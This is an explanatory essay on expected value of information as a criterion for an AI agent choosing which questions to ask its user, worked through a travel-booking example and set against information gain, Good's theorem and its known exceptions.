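# Expected value of information as a criterion for choosing what an AI agent should ask, and the cost of computing it

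## What does an agent need before it can weigh a question?

Expected value of information (EVOI) measures how much a question is worth to someone making a decision. It is the average gain from deciding after hearing the answer instead of deciding now. The measure comes from statistics and decision analysis, where the "question" was usually a test or a sample. Researchers in artificial intelligence later adopted it so that a software agent could choose what to ask its user before acting.

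An agent needs a measure such as expected value of information (EVOI) because its user's attention is limited. *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems* (Cohn, 2016), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, uses the example of a program that recommends housing in Boston. The program does not know how its user weighs cost against safety or closeness to public transport. It could ask about any of these, or about many other things, but some of the answers would not change its recommendation. EVOI ranks the questions by how much they are expected to improve the recommendation. To compute that ranking, the program has to work out what it would recommend after each possible answer, which means solving its original problem many times.

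### Models, beliefs and decisions

Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to book a trip to another city. The assistant can book a train, which is cheap and pleasant but arrives after noon, or a flight, which arrives before noon. It puts the probability that the user has to arrive before noon at 0.2. Scored by how well it serves the user, the train gets 10 if a later arrival is fine and 0 if it would make the user miss the purpose of the trip. The flight gets 6 either way.

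| Decision | Later arrival is fine (probability 0.8) | Must arrive before noon (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Flight | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two middle columns are the assistant's *models*. A model, ω, is a hypothesis about the user's preferences or about the world that fixes the value of every decision the agent could take. That value can be an average over chance outcomes. If trains on this line sometimes break down, the 10 already averages over good and bad days. In Cohn's housing example, a model is a list of weights, one for each thing the user might care about, and the value of a flat is the weighted sum of its features.

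The probabilities at the top of the columns are the assistant's *belief*, ψ, which gives a probability to every model. With two models, ψ is just two numbers. The housing program has a continuous range of possible weights, so its belief is a probability density and the sums below become integrals, but nothing else changes.

A *decision*, u, is what the agent commits to once it has finished asking. Cohn uses the word for all of the agent's future behaviour, however long that lasts, and assumes a finite set U of decisions to choose from. Somebody has to draw up that set first. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, which laid out much of this framework, held that people pick their "reasonable contenders" by intuition and that formal methods help only afterwards. If the best option (a night bus, say) isn't on the assistant's list, the assistant can't find it by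 calculating over the list.

With V(u, ω) for the value of decision u under model ω, the expected value of a decision under a belief is the average over models:

V(u, ψ) = Σ ψ(ω) · V(u, ω), summing over all models ω

For the train this is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and for the flight it is 6. The best decision under the belief is the one with the highest expected value, and that highest value has its own symbol:

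V∗(ψ) = the maximum of V(u, ψ) over all decisions u in U

So if the assistant asks nothing, it should book the train, even though this will serve one user in five badly. V∗(ψ) is then 8.

This holds even if the belief is only roughly right. If p is the probability that the user must arrive before noon, the train is worth 10 × (1 − p), which is more than the flight's 6 as long as p is below 0.4. An assistant that started from 0.1 or 0.3 would make the same booking, and an answer could change it only by raising p above 0.4.

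### What an answer does to the belief

When an answer arrives, the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. Each model gains or loses probability according to how strongly it predicted the answer that came. If the agent asks question q and hears answer j, the new probability of model ω is

ψ(ω | q = j) = Pr(q = j | ω) · ψ(ω) / Σ Pr(q = j | ω′) · ψ(ω′), summing over all models ω′

The belief before the answer is the *prior* and the belief after it is the *posterior*. The sum in the denominator is the overall probability of hearing answer j, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

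The assistant could simply ask whether the user must be there before noon. Suppose it could also ask less direct things, and that it has some idea of how users in each situation tend to reply:

| Question | Chance of "yes" if user must arrive before noon | Chance of "yes" if later is fine | Belief in "before noon" after "yes" | Belief in "before noon" after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must you be there before noon? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
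| Is the trip for a meeting? | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Do you like window seats? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The probability of a "yes" to the meeting question is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.34. Users who must arrive early account for 0.18 of that, so a "yes" raises the probability of an early deadline to 0.18 / 0.34, or about 0.53. This is above the 0.4 threshold, so the assistant should switch to the flight, as the train is now worth only about 4.7. A "no" lowers the probability to 0.03 and raises the train's value to about 9.7. The window-seat question doesn't change the probability, because both kinds of user answer it alike.

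A question enters Bayes' rule only through the numbers Pr(q = j | ω), the probability of each answer j under each model ω. Cohn concludes that these numbers completely define how asking can change the agent's knowledge. If "Are you packing a suit?" produced "yes" with the same probabilities as the question about the meeting, 0.9 and 0.2, the two questions would be equivalent for this decision. A program can therefore compare questions about tastes, facts and choices between options without understanding any of them.

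It also depends heavily on those numbers, which are the agent's own model of how the user talks. Answers from a user who misreads the question, or who says "yes" to everything, carry less information than they appear to. The agent can allow for this by moving the probabilities closer together. But if the probabilities are wrong, Bayes' rule will still return a confident posterior, and nothing in the calculation will reveal the error. The framework also assumes that asking a question doesn't change what is true. The user either has a deadline or does not, and the question only reveals which. A question that led the user to form a preference on the spot would violate this assumption.

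Under this rule, the agent cannot expect before asking that the answer will move its belief in a particular direction. In the meeting example, the posterior is 0.53 with probability 0.34 and 0.03 with probability 0.66. Their weighted average, before rounding, is exactly the 0.2 the assistant started with. Any gain from asking a question comes from being able to decide differently after different answers.

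### When the decision is a whole policy

Booking one ticket is a single act, but many agents have to act repeatedly, and each step changes what is possible at the next. The usual formal description of this situation is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which goes back to Richard Bellman in 1957. An MDP has a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions it can take, a transition function and a reward function. The transition function, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function measures how good it is to reach each state.

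If the assistant guided its user through the whole journey, a state might record the user's location, the time and which tickets are still valid. The actions would include waiting, rebooking and calling a taxi. The transition function would give the probability of a delay or a missed connection, and the reward would come mostly on arrival.

A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives an action for every state. Because it covers contingencies ("if the connection is gone, rebook; otherwise wait"), an agent can choose a policy once, at the start, and then follow it. The value of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from following it. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

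When the agent knows the MDP, standard algorithms find the best policy. Value iteration, for example, starts with a guess at the value of each state. It then updates every guess by looking one step ahead and taking the action with the highest reward plus discounted value of where it leads, and repeats this until the values stop changing. This avoids listing every policy, of which there are 4^20, more than a trillion, with 4 actions and 20 states.

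The earlier scheme still applies, but each model ω is now an entire MDP. The models may differ in their rewards, if the agent is unsure what the user wants, or in their transitions, if it is unsure how the world works. The belief is a distribution over MDPs, and the decision is a policy. The agent looks for the single policy with the highest average value over all the MDPs it considers possible. That policy may not be the best one for any individual MDP. For example, a refundable ticket can be the sensible purchase for a traveler who is unsure of their plans, even if they would buy a different ticket once they knew them.

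*Planning* means finding the decision with the highest expected value under a given belief, together with that value, whether the search is large or small. For the travel assistant, planning means comparing 8 with 6. It can take a long computation when an agent is choosing among policies, and even when it is making a one-off decision. Cohn points out that a housing recommender may have to search a very large number of properties or solve an NP-hard constraint problem, a kind for which no known method solves every case efficiently.

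### Where the idea came from

Methods for valuing information are older than software agents. In a later account of how decision analysis developed, Raiffa wrote that he had started from game theory and Abraham Wald's statistics, and that Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) convinced him that classical statistics was the wrong tool for making decisions. The book he then wrote with Robert Schlaifer describes a decision as a game of four moves against chance. The decision maker picks an experiment, chance determines its outcome, the decision maker picks an act, and chance reveals the true state of the world. To play well, the decision maker works backwards, finding the best act for each possible outcome before comparing the experiments. An agent that can ask before it acts faces the same problem, with questions as the experiments and answers as the outcomes.

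One of their examples shows that a useful answer may still not be worth getting. A component for an electronic system needs adjusting with probability 0.3. Adjusting it by hand costs extra and gives a utility of 82 whatever its condition. Installing it untouched gives 100 if it was fine and 36 if it was not, or about 81 on average. An expensive, fallible test could settle the choice, since a good result would make it best to leave the component alone and a bad one would make it best to adjust it. But testing first has an expected utility of only 76 once the expense is included, so the best choice is to adjust the component without testing it.

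Raiffa and Schlaifer called the increase in utility from learning an outcome "the value of the information". They thought any given formula in their book had probably appeared elsewhere already, and they left it to historians to assign the credit.

Five years later Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, argued for putting a price on information in "Information Value Theory" (1966; reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984). He criticized the habit of applying Claude Shannon's measure of information outside communications engineering. Shannon's measure depends only on probabilities. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either contains the same amount of information. Howard argued that no theory of that kind could measure how much an uncertainty matters to someone making a decision, because it leaves out the consequences.

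His alternative was to imagine a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity, and to ask what the offer is worth. In his example, a company bids for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its own cost in advance would add only 1/96. Knowing the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling the profit, even though the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide. This is because the company could bid just under the rival whenever the rival bid exceeds its own expected cost, and stay out otherwise. Knowing both would add 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the separate gains. A real expert can do no better than a clairvoyant, so these figures are the most the company should pay for advice. For example, it should pay an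 accountant no more than 1/96 to estimate its own cost, however accurate the estimate.

In these early examples the decision maker knows what it wants but is unsure about the world. An agent working for somebody else is often unsure what that person wants. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, noted that decision theory calls for the user's full utility function, which is often infeasible to extract because there are too many outcomes to ask about. They treated the utility function as unknown, with a prior that an agent might learn from similar people, and used the value of information to pick the next question. According to *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, theirs was the main early attempt to weigh the effort of questioning a user against the quality of the resulting decision.

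According to Cohn, most later work dealt with one-off choices. Once the user's preferences were known, finding the best decision took fairly little computation, and the heavy computation went into updating the belief about those preferences. Cohn studied agents for which planning takes a lot of computation even before they consider asking anything.

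## How is the expected value of information of a question defined?

If the travel assistant had to book now, it would choose the train, which is worth 8 on average. Suppose it first asks whether the user must arrive before noon, and that users always answer this truthfully. With probability 0.2 the answer is "yes" and it books the flight, worth 6. With probability 0.8 the answer is "no" and it books the train, now worth 10. Deciding after the answer is therefore worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.2 on average, so the EVOI of the question is 9.2 − 8 = 1.2.

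For any question, the calculation takes the value of the best decision after each answer, averages these values by the probability of each answer, and subtracts the value of the best decision now:

EVOI(q, ψ) = Σ Pr(q = j) · V∗(ψ | q = j) − V∗(ψ), summing over the answers j = 1 to k

Here Pr(q = j) is the overall probability of hearing answer j, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. Cohn, Singh and Durfee (2014), in *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems*, describe the expected value of information as the expected increase in value from asking q and then no further questions.

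The subtracted term is the same for every question, so an agent that only needs to rank questions can leave it out. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) calls what remains the "posterior expected utility" of the question. The subtracted term matters when the agent is deciding whether to ask at all.

Applied to the three questions from the previous section, the formula gives:

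| Question | Chance of "yes" | Best booking after "yes" | Best booking after "no" | Expected value after asking | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must you be there before noon? | 0.2 | Flight (6) | Train (10) | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Is the trip for a meeting? | 0.34 | Flight (6) | Train (9.7) | 8.44 | 0.44 |
| Do you like window seats? | 0.5 | Train (8) | Train (8) | 8 | 0 |

If the user answers "yes" to the first question, the assistant's best option is worth 6, less than the 8 it expected before asking. The answer hasn't harmed the user, because they always had to arrive early, and without the question the assistant would have booked a train worth 0 to them. The gain from a "yes" is therefore 6 − 0 = 6. The gain from a "no" is zero, because the assistant would have booked that train anyway. Weighting these gains by their probabilities gives 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.2, the same value as before.

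The same reasoning gives a second way to write the formula. If u∗ is the best decision without asking, then

EVOI(q, ψ) = Σ Pr(q = j) · [V∗(ψ | q = j) − V(u∗, ψ | q = j)]

Each bracket compares the action the agent would take after answer j with the one it would have taken without asking, using the agent's belief after the answer to evaluate both.

### Why it is never negative

None of those brackets can be negative. The agent can ignore the answer and still choose u∗, so the best decision after the answer is worth at least as much as u∗. EVOI is the average of these brackets, so no question has a negative EVOI under the agent's own belief.

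Cohn and colleagues prove this in one line with Jensen's inequality. The value of deciding now is the highest average that a single decision can reach across all the answers. The value of deciding later is the average of the highest values, with a separate decision for each answer:

max over u of Σ Pr(q = j) · V(u, ψ | q = j) ≤ Σ Pr(q = j) · max over u of V(u, ψ | q = j)

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to taxation. Suppose a government wants to maximize total income after tax. It can impose one tax regime on the whole United States, or give each state the regime that is best for that state. The second option yields at least as much income in every state, so it yields at least as much in total. The states correspond to the possible answers, and the tax regimes to the decisions.

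Jensen's inequality can also be seen on a graph of the value of the best decision against p, again the probability that the user must arrive before noon. The graph falls in a straight line from 10 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.4, where the flight becomes a better choice than the train, and is flat from there on. It is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. Each answer to a yes-or-no question leads to a posterior, and so to a point on the graph. Because the posteriors average out to the prior, the expected value of the best decision after asking is the height at the prior of the line between the two points. For the noon question, answered truthfully, the line runs from 10 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 1, and its height at p = 0.2 is 9.2. EVOI is the gap between the line and the graph at the prior.

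In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms draws this picture and reproduces a similar one that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched in the 1920s but never published.

The gap is zero when both posteriors lie on the same straight stretch of the graph, which happens when the same decision is best after every answer. This can be true even when the answers change the belief a lot. If a question had two equally likely answers, one lowering p to 0.05 and the other raising it to 0.35, the assistant would know much more after asking but would book the train in both cases, so the question would have an EVOI of zero.

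It also follows that a question's value depends on what the agent already believes. With truthful answers, the EVOI of the noon question is 6p when p is below 0.4, and 4(1 − p) above that. It peaks at 2.4 when p is 0.4, where the train and the flight are equally good. If the assistant were already 99 per cent sure that a later arrival is fine, the question would be worth only 0.06.

The expected value of information is an average over the possible answers, calculated before the agent asks. Although this average is never negative, a true answer can still leave the agent worse off in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors is worth 8 whatever the weather. Going out is worth 14 in sunshine, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, which averages 7,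 so it is better to stay in. If someone learns that it is either sunny or windy, the expected value of going out rises to 10, and going out becomes the better choice. If it is in fact windy, they get 6 by going out, when without the information they would have stayed in and got 8.

### Perfect information as an upper limit

The most a question could do is reveal the true model. The agent would then take the best decision for that model, whichever it turned out to be. The gain it can expect from this is the *expected value of perfect information*:

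EVPI(ψ) = Σ ψ(ω) · (max over u of V(u, ω)) − V∗(ψ), summing over all models ω

The expected value of perfect information is the upper limit on what a question can be worth. It is the value of having Howard's clairvoyant resolve everything the agent is unsure about. For the travel assistant, it is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 10 − 8 = 1.2. The noon question reaches this limit when it is answered truthfully, because the answer reveals which of the two models is true.

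No question can have an expected value higher than EVPI. An answer that leaves several models possible forces the agent to pick one decision for all of them, and by the argument about taxes, that can't do better than picking the best decision for each. The agent can calculate this upper bound without considering any particular question. If the burden of an interruption on the user is more than 1.2, no question is worth asking, and the assistant can stop looking for a better wording.

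A question can have the highest possible EVOI without revealing which model is true. Cohn and colleagues point out that "What is the optimal decision?" is such a question, since a correct answer lets the agent act as well as it would if it knew the true model. If the assistant had a hundred models of its user but could choose only the train or the flight, a reliable answer to "train or flight?" would be worth as much as knowing which of the hundred was true.

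The difficulty moves to the user, who has to know the answer. A user can easily name the better of two tickets, but a housing program can't ask its user to name the best of ten thousand flats, because finding it is the program's job. Cohn and colleagues attribute much of the burden to the number of possible answers, which here equals the number of decisions.

### Answers that may be wrong

So far, users have always answered the noon question correctly. Suppose instead that they do so only 90 per cent of the time, whichever situation they are in. The assistant then hears "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. A "yes" raises p to 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, so the flight is still the better choice. A "no" lowers p to about 0.03, and the assistant books the train, whose expected value is now about 9.73. The expected value after asking is 0.26 × 6 + 0.74 × 9.73 = 8.76, so EVOI is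 0.76, more than a third lower than when users always answer correctly.

| Accuracy of the answer | p after "yes" | p after "no" | Booking after "yes" | EVOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | Flight | 1.2 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.03 | Flight | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.06 | Flight | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.27 | 0.14 | Train | 0 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | Train | 0 |

At 60 per cent accuracy the answer still carries information, since a "yes" raises p from 0.2 to 0.27. But the flight becomes the better booking only when p passes 0.4, so the assistant would book the train whatever the answer. EVOI is therefore zero from 50 per cent accuracy, where the answers are pure noise, up to about 73 per cent. Above that point it rises linearly with accuracy a, as 4.4a − 3.2.

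People are more likely to pick the wrong option when the options are close in value than when a lot depends on the choice, and a fixed error rate doesn't capture this. Vendrov and colleagues, who study recommender systems, use a *logistic* model of answers that does. They ask the user to choose among several items, and the probability of choosing an item is proportional to e raised to the power u/τ, where u is the item's value to the user and τ is a "temperature" that sets how noisy the choices are. The user nearly always picks the best item when τ is close to zero, and picks almost at random when τ is very large.

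If the assistant asks "train or flight?" and τ is 2, a user who can arrive later picks the train 88 per cent of the time, and a user who must arrive early picks the flight 95 per cent of the time. The second user makes fewer mistakes because they would lose 6 rather than 4 by choosing wrong. The EVOI of the question is about 0.76, almost the same as with a flat error rate of one in ten. The EVOI drops to 0.12 when τ is 4 and to zero when τ is 8.

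### The cost of asking, and when to stop

Asking takes up the user's time and attention, and sometimes a fare goes up while the agent waits for a reply. If c is the cost of a question, in the same units as the value of the decisions, the agent should ask only if

EVOI(q, ψ) > c

The assistant should therefore ask the truthful noon question if an interruption costs less than 1.2. At 90 per cent accuracy, the limit is 0.76.

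When questions differ in cost, the agent should pick the one with the highest EVOI minus cost, which may not be the most informative one. Suppose interrupting the user costs 1, but the assistant can check a calendar at a cost of 0.1 to see whether the trip is for a meeting, and the calendar is as reliable as the meeting question above. The noon question is worth 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 after its cost, and checking the calendar is worth 0.44 − 0.1 = 0.34, so the assistant should check the calendar first.

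Pettigrew notes that the cost of asking can vary with the state of the world, in which case the agent subtracts it in each possible state before averaging. For example, if the flight loses 1 in value while the assistant waits, the delay hurts only the users who need the flight. If users answer truthfully, the delay lowers the expected gain from 1.2 to 1.0. Pettigrew handles opportunity cost differently, by comparing asking with whatever else the agent could do with the time.

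In practice, the hardest part is measuring a user's annoyance in the same units as the harm from a missed appointment. Designers often avoid this problem by having the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, object that such thresholds need tuning for each task. They propose that language-model agents instead weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires from the user.

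The travel example shows that a confidence threshold ignores the stakes. The assistant is 80 per cent confident that the train is the right booking. If every value in the problem were ten times as large, its confidence would still be 80 per cent, but the value of a truthful answer to the noon question would rise from 1.2 to 12. If an interruption reduces value by 2 in both cases, the assistant should ask only in the second.

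The same comparison can serve as a stopping rule. After each answer the agent updates its belief, recalculates the EVOI of the remaining questions, and makes its decision once no question's EVOI exceeds its cost. Vendrov and colleagues suggest using EVOI this way. The rule can stop too early because it values each question as if it were the last, and several questions may be worth asking together even when none of them is worth asking alone.

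If information is free, an agent may never stop gathering it. Skyrms imagines a decision maker who can always get more free information and put off the decision. At each step, learning before deciding looks at least as good as deciding at once, but someone who always learns first will never act. The comparison has to include the possibility that no decision gets made.

### Good's theorem and its conditions

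Free information never has negative expected value. Philosophers call this result *Good's theorem*, after the statistician I. J. Good, who proved it in a 1967 note. According to Torsell's *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), Good was replying to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given the name of its jockey, and another given everything we know about the race. If both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, why should we bet according to the second? Good answered that anyone who maximizes expected utility will expect to do at least as well with the additional evidence. Torsell finds a forerunner of this argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Pettigrew traces the definition of the value of evidence to the same paper.

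The proof depends on several conditions, most of which Skyrms sets out explicitly. The information must be free, and getting it must not change the facts or the available options. The decision maker must be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. It must also rank options by expected utility, using probabilities that don't depend on which option it chooses.

Pettigrew adds that what the decision maker learns must be true and must come from a fixed list of possibilities, exactly one of which holds. These conditions allow for users who make mistakes, because the assistant learns that the user said "yes", and that is true even if the user was wrong to say it.

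Ahmed and Salow give an example in which the possibilities overlap. Someone glances at an unmarked clock face with sixty possible hand positions, and can tell where the hand points only to within one position either way. If it points to 53, they learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the glance makes "even" look likely when the truth is odd, and the reverse happens when the truth is even. A person who looks before betting on odd or even will lose every time, and can know this in advance. Philosophers dispute whether perception works like this. A program that reads a typed "yes" or "no" can tell exactly which answer it received, so this exception hardly applies to the kind of agent discussed here.

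### When people react to the question

The condition that asking must not change anything is easier to break. Skyrms illustrates this with a film scene in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check and so uses it up.

People can also change their answers because they know what the agent will do with them. Suppose a company runs the travel assistant for its staff, the values in the table are the company's, and the employees would all rather fly. Once they notice that "yes" gets them a flight, they will all say "yes". An assistant that still trusts their answers will book only flights, worth 6 to the company, which would have received 8 if the assistant had asked nothing.

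An assistant that foresaw this could ignore the answers and keep its 8. But ignoring the answer doesn't help if other people respond to the asking itself. For example, an insurer that learns a customer has taken a genetic test may change the terms it offers, and the customer might have done better without the test. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes a common view among Bayesians that apparent exceptions to Good's result involve a hidden cost of learning. On that view, the worse terms are a cost of taking the test.

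### Agents that do not maximize expected utility

Good's theorem can also fail for agents that follow a different rule of choice. Pettigrew shows this for people who dislike unknown probabilities, using an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. When a prize depends on the color of a ball drawn from the urn, most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know the chances of the options they prefer.

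They could be told, before choosing, whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, both choices come down to red against black. Anyone who then prefers red must reverse their second preference, and anyone who then prefers black must reverse their first. If the ball is yellow, the options in each pair pay the same. So in one of the two problems, they can foresee that the information will lead them to an option they now think worse, and they would pay not to hear it. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) reach the related result that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible decision theories for such agents.

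Another exception comes from *evidential decision theory*, which judges an act partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. Skyrms adapts Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because that choice is evidence that it contains the million.

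Suppose the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about players who look. After looking, the player would take both boxes whatever was in the opaque one, and being someone who takes both is a sign that the opaque box is empty. So an evidential decision theorist will presumably refuse to look. Skyrms finds that Good's theorem still holds in causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes.

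Some philosophers and economists treat such refusals as an argument against the theories that produce them, because they think no rational person would turn down free information. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, replies that ordinary expected-utility maximizers must sometimes refuse it too, if they aren't certain that they will update correctly. In one of Neth's examples, Ann can watch one toss of a coin of unknown bias before betting on the next. If she doesn't watch, the best she can expect is 0. If she watches and reasons well, she will take a small bet worth 1/3 on average. If she watches and overreacts, she will take a large bet worth −2. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven, she does better not to watch.

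Most of these exceptions don't apply to an agent programmed to maximize expected value and apply Bayes' rule. Such an agent is much more vulnerable to errors in its model of the user.

### When the agent is wrong about its user

Suppose the assistant assumes that answers to the noon question are 90 per cent accurate, when in fact users misread the question and reply at random. It calculates that asking raises the expected value from 8 to 8.76. But half the users say "yes" and half say "no", regardless of their deadlines. The assistant books the flight, worth 6, after a "yes" and the train, still worth 8, after a "no". The true expected value is therefore 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 7, so asking lowers the expected value by 1 even with no penalty for asking.

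This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which concerns the value of asking under the agent's own belief. The loss appears only when someone evaluates the agent's decisions with the true probabilities of the answers. Neth proposes a similar, general measure of the value of information, which evaluates the decisions the agent will really make after learning from an independent standpoint. Those decisions may not be the ones it should make. Neth's standpoint is the agent's present belief, and the doubt concerns its future reasoning, whereas the standpoint here is the true probabilities of users' answers.

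Smaller errors do less harm. An assistant that books the flight after "yes" and the train after "no" achieves a true expected value of 4.8 + 4.4b, where b is the real accuracy of the answers. This exceeds 8, the expected value without asking, only if b is more than about 0.73. If the assistant assumes 90 per cent accuracy and the real figure is 80, asking still adds 0.32, rather than the 0.76 it expected. If the real figure is 60, asking lowers the expected value to 7.44.

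In this example, underrating the accuracy of the user's answers is safer than overrating it, which can leave the user worse off than if the agent had never asked. At worst, an agent that underrates the answers misses the gain from asking. An assistant that assumed 60 per cent accuracy when the true figure was 90 would not ask, and would miss a gain of 0.76, but its bookings would still be worth 8.

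The agent can guard against unreliable answers by including its doubts in its model of the user. If it thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the answers are random, and otherwise trusts them at 90 per cent, it should treat a single answer as 80 per cent accurate, which gives the question an EVOI of 0.32. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the effective accuracy is 70 per cent and the EVOI is zero, so it wouldn't ask. The EVOI calculation can't determine how much doubt is right. To find that out, the agent or its designers would have to compare users' past answers with what those users turned out to need.

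## How does this criterion differ from reducing uncertainty or limiting regret?

Many systems that ask questions rank them by something other than EVOI, most commonly by *information gain*, the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, derived this measure from Shannon's work and used it to design experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An agent that asks before acting has a decision to make, and for such an agent the two criteria can rank questions differently.

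### Information gain and the seat question

The usual measure of uncertainty in a belief is its *entropy*:

H(ψ) = − Σ ψ(ω) · log₂ ψ(ω), summing over all models ω

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain of one model. With two models it is highest, at 1 bit, when both are equally likely. Information gain is the expected drop in entropy:

IG(q, ψ) = H(ψ) − Σ Pr(q = j) · H(ψ | q = j), summing over the answers j = 1 to k

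Like EVOI, this average is never negative. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out that it is zero only if the answer is independent of the models. A particular answer can still leave the agent less certain than before. If the user says the trip is for a meeting, the travel assistant's probability of an early deadline rises from 0.2 to 0.53, and the entropy rises from 0.72 bits to almost 1.

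In the earlier sections the assistant's models covered only the deadline, so a question about window seats told it nothing. Suppose it now also wonders whether the user prefers a window or an aisle seat, and thinks the two equally likely whatever the deadline. The railway and the airline both assign seats at check-in, so the assistant can't act on the preference. It now has four models, one for each combination of deadline and seat, and its belief has an entropy of 1.72 bits. If the user answers the noon and seat questions truthfully, the scores are:

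| Question | Information gain | EVOI |
|---|---|---|
| Window or aisle? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Must you be there before noon? | 0.72 bits | 1.2 |
| Is the trip for a meeting? | 0.25 bits | 0.44 |

An assistant that ranks questions by information gain will ask about the seat. It will learn more than it could from either of the other questions, but it will book the same train it would have booked without asking.

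One remedy is to count only information about the deadline. The seat question then scores zero, and the other two keep their order. The best question can depend heavily on what the agent is trying to learn about. *Optimal experimental design* illustrates this with a single sensor in a square area, where a substance spreads from an unknown point and drifts towards one corner. The best place to put the sensor for locating the source is far from the best place for predicting the concentration at a particular spot later.

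Even when everything the agent might learn is relevant, the number of bits doesn't measure how much the answer matters. If the assistant also had to order a meal, and the user was equally likely to want either of two dishes, asking which one they want would yield one bit. But if the wrong dish is only 0.5 worse for the user than the right one, the question has an EVOI of 0.25, about a fifth of the EVOI of the noon question.

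An answer can also make the agent more certain than its decision requires. *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) gives an example in which a system acts if the probability of a hypothesis reaches 0.8, and can read one of two sensors first. One sensor yields 0.53 bits about the hypothesis and the other 0.28. If the system reads the less informative sensor, there is on average a 90.5 per cent chance that reading the other one too would leave its decision unchanged. If it reads the more informative sensor first, the chance is 80.5 per cent. Part of the reason is that a negative reading from the more informative sensor lowers the probability to 0.06, while one from the other sensor lowers it to 0.2, which is already far below 0.8. Chen and colleagues call this extra certainty "superfluous information". Their measure of how stable the decision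 is differs from EVOI, but both depend on which side of a threshold the belief ends up.

### When the two criteria agree

EVOI is a reduction in uncertainty if the agent measures uncertainty by the loss it still expects when it makes its best decision. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) sets out this result, which goes back to DeGroot (1962). For any decision problem, this expected loss behaves like an entropy because no experiment can increase it on average.

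If the travel assistant measures its loss against the best booking for each user, its expected loss before asking is 1.2, which equals the expected value of perfect information. A truthful answer to the noon question lowers this loss to 0, one to the meeting question lowers it to 0.76 on average, and one to the seat question leaves it at 1.2. These reductions equal the three EVOIs in the table.

Shannon's entropy corresponds to a decision problem in which the agent has to announce a probability for every model, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. For this task, information gain and EVOI are the same quantity. According to *Optimal experimental design*, Bernardo used this argument in 1979 to give Lindley's measure a basis in decision theory. The argument makes information gain the right criterion for an agent whose job is to report what it believes,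 which is close to what Lindley had in mind, but not necessarily for an assistant whose job is to book travel.

The two criteria also agree when one question is a noisier version of another. Someone who had the 90 per cent accurate answers to the noon question could turn them into 80 per cent accurate ones by flipping some at random, so neither criterion can rank the noisier question higher. David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that, with finitely many models, one question is at least as good as another for every decision problem only if the other is a noisier version of it. Nobody can produce the answer to the noon question by adding noise to the answer about seats, or the reverse, so each is the better question for some decisions. For example, an assistant that chose seats but not transport should ask about the seat.

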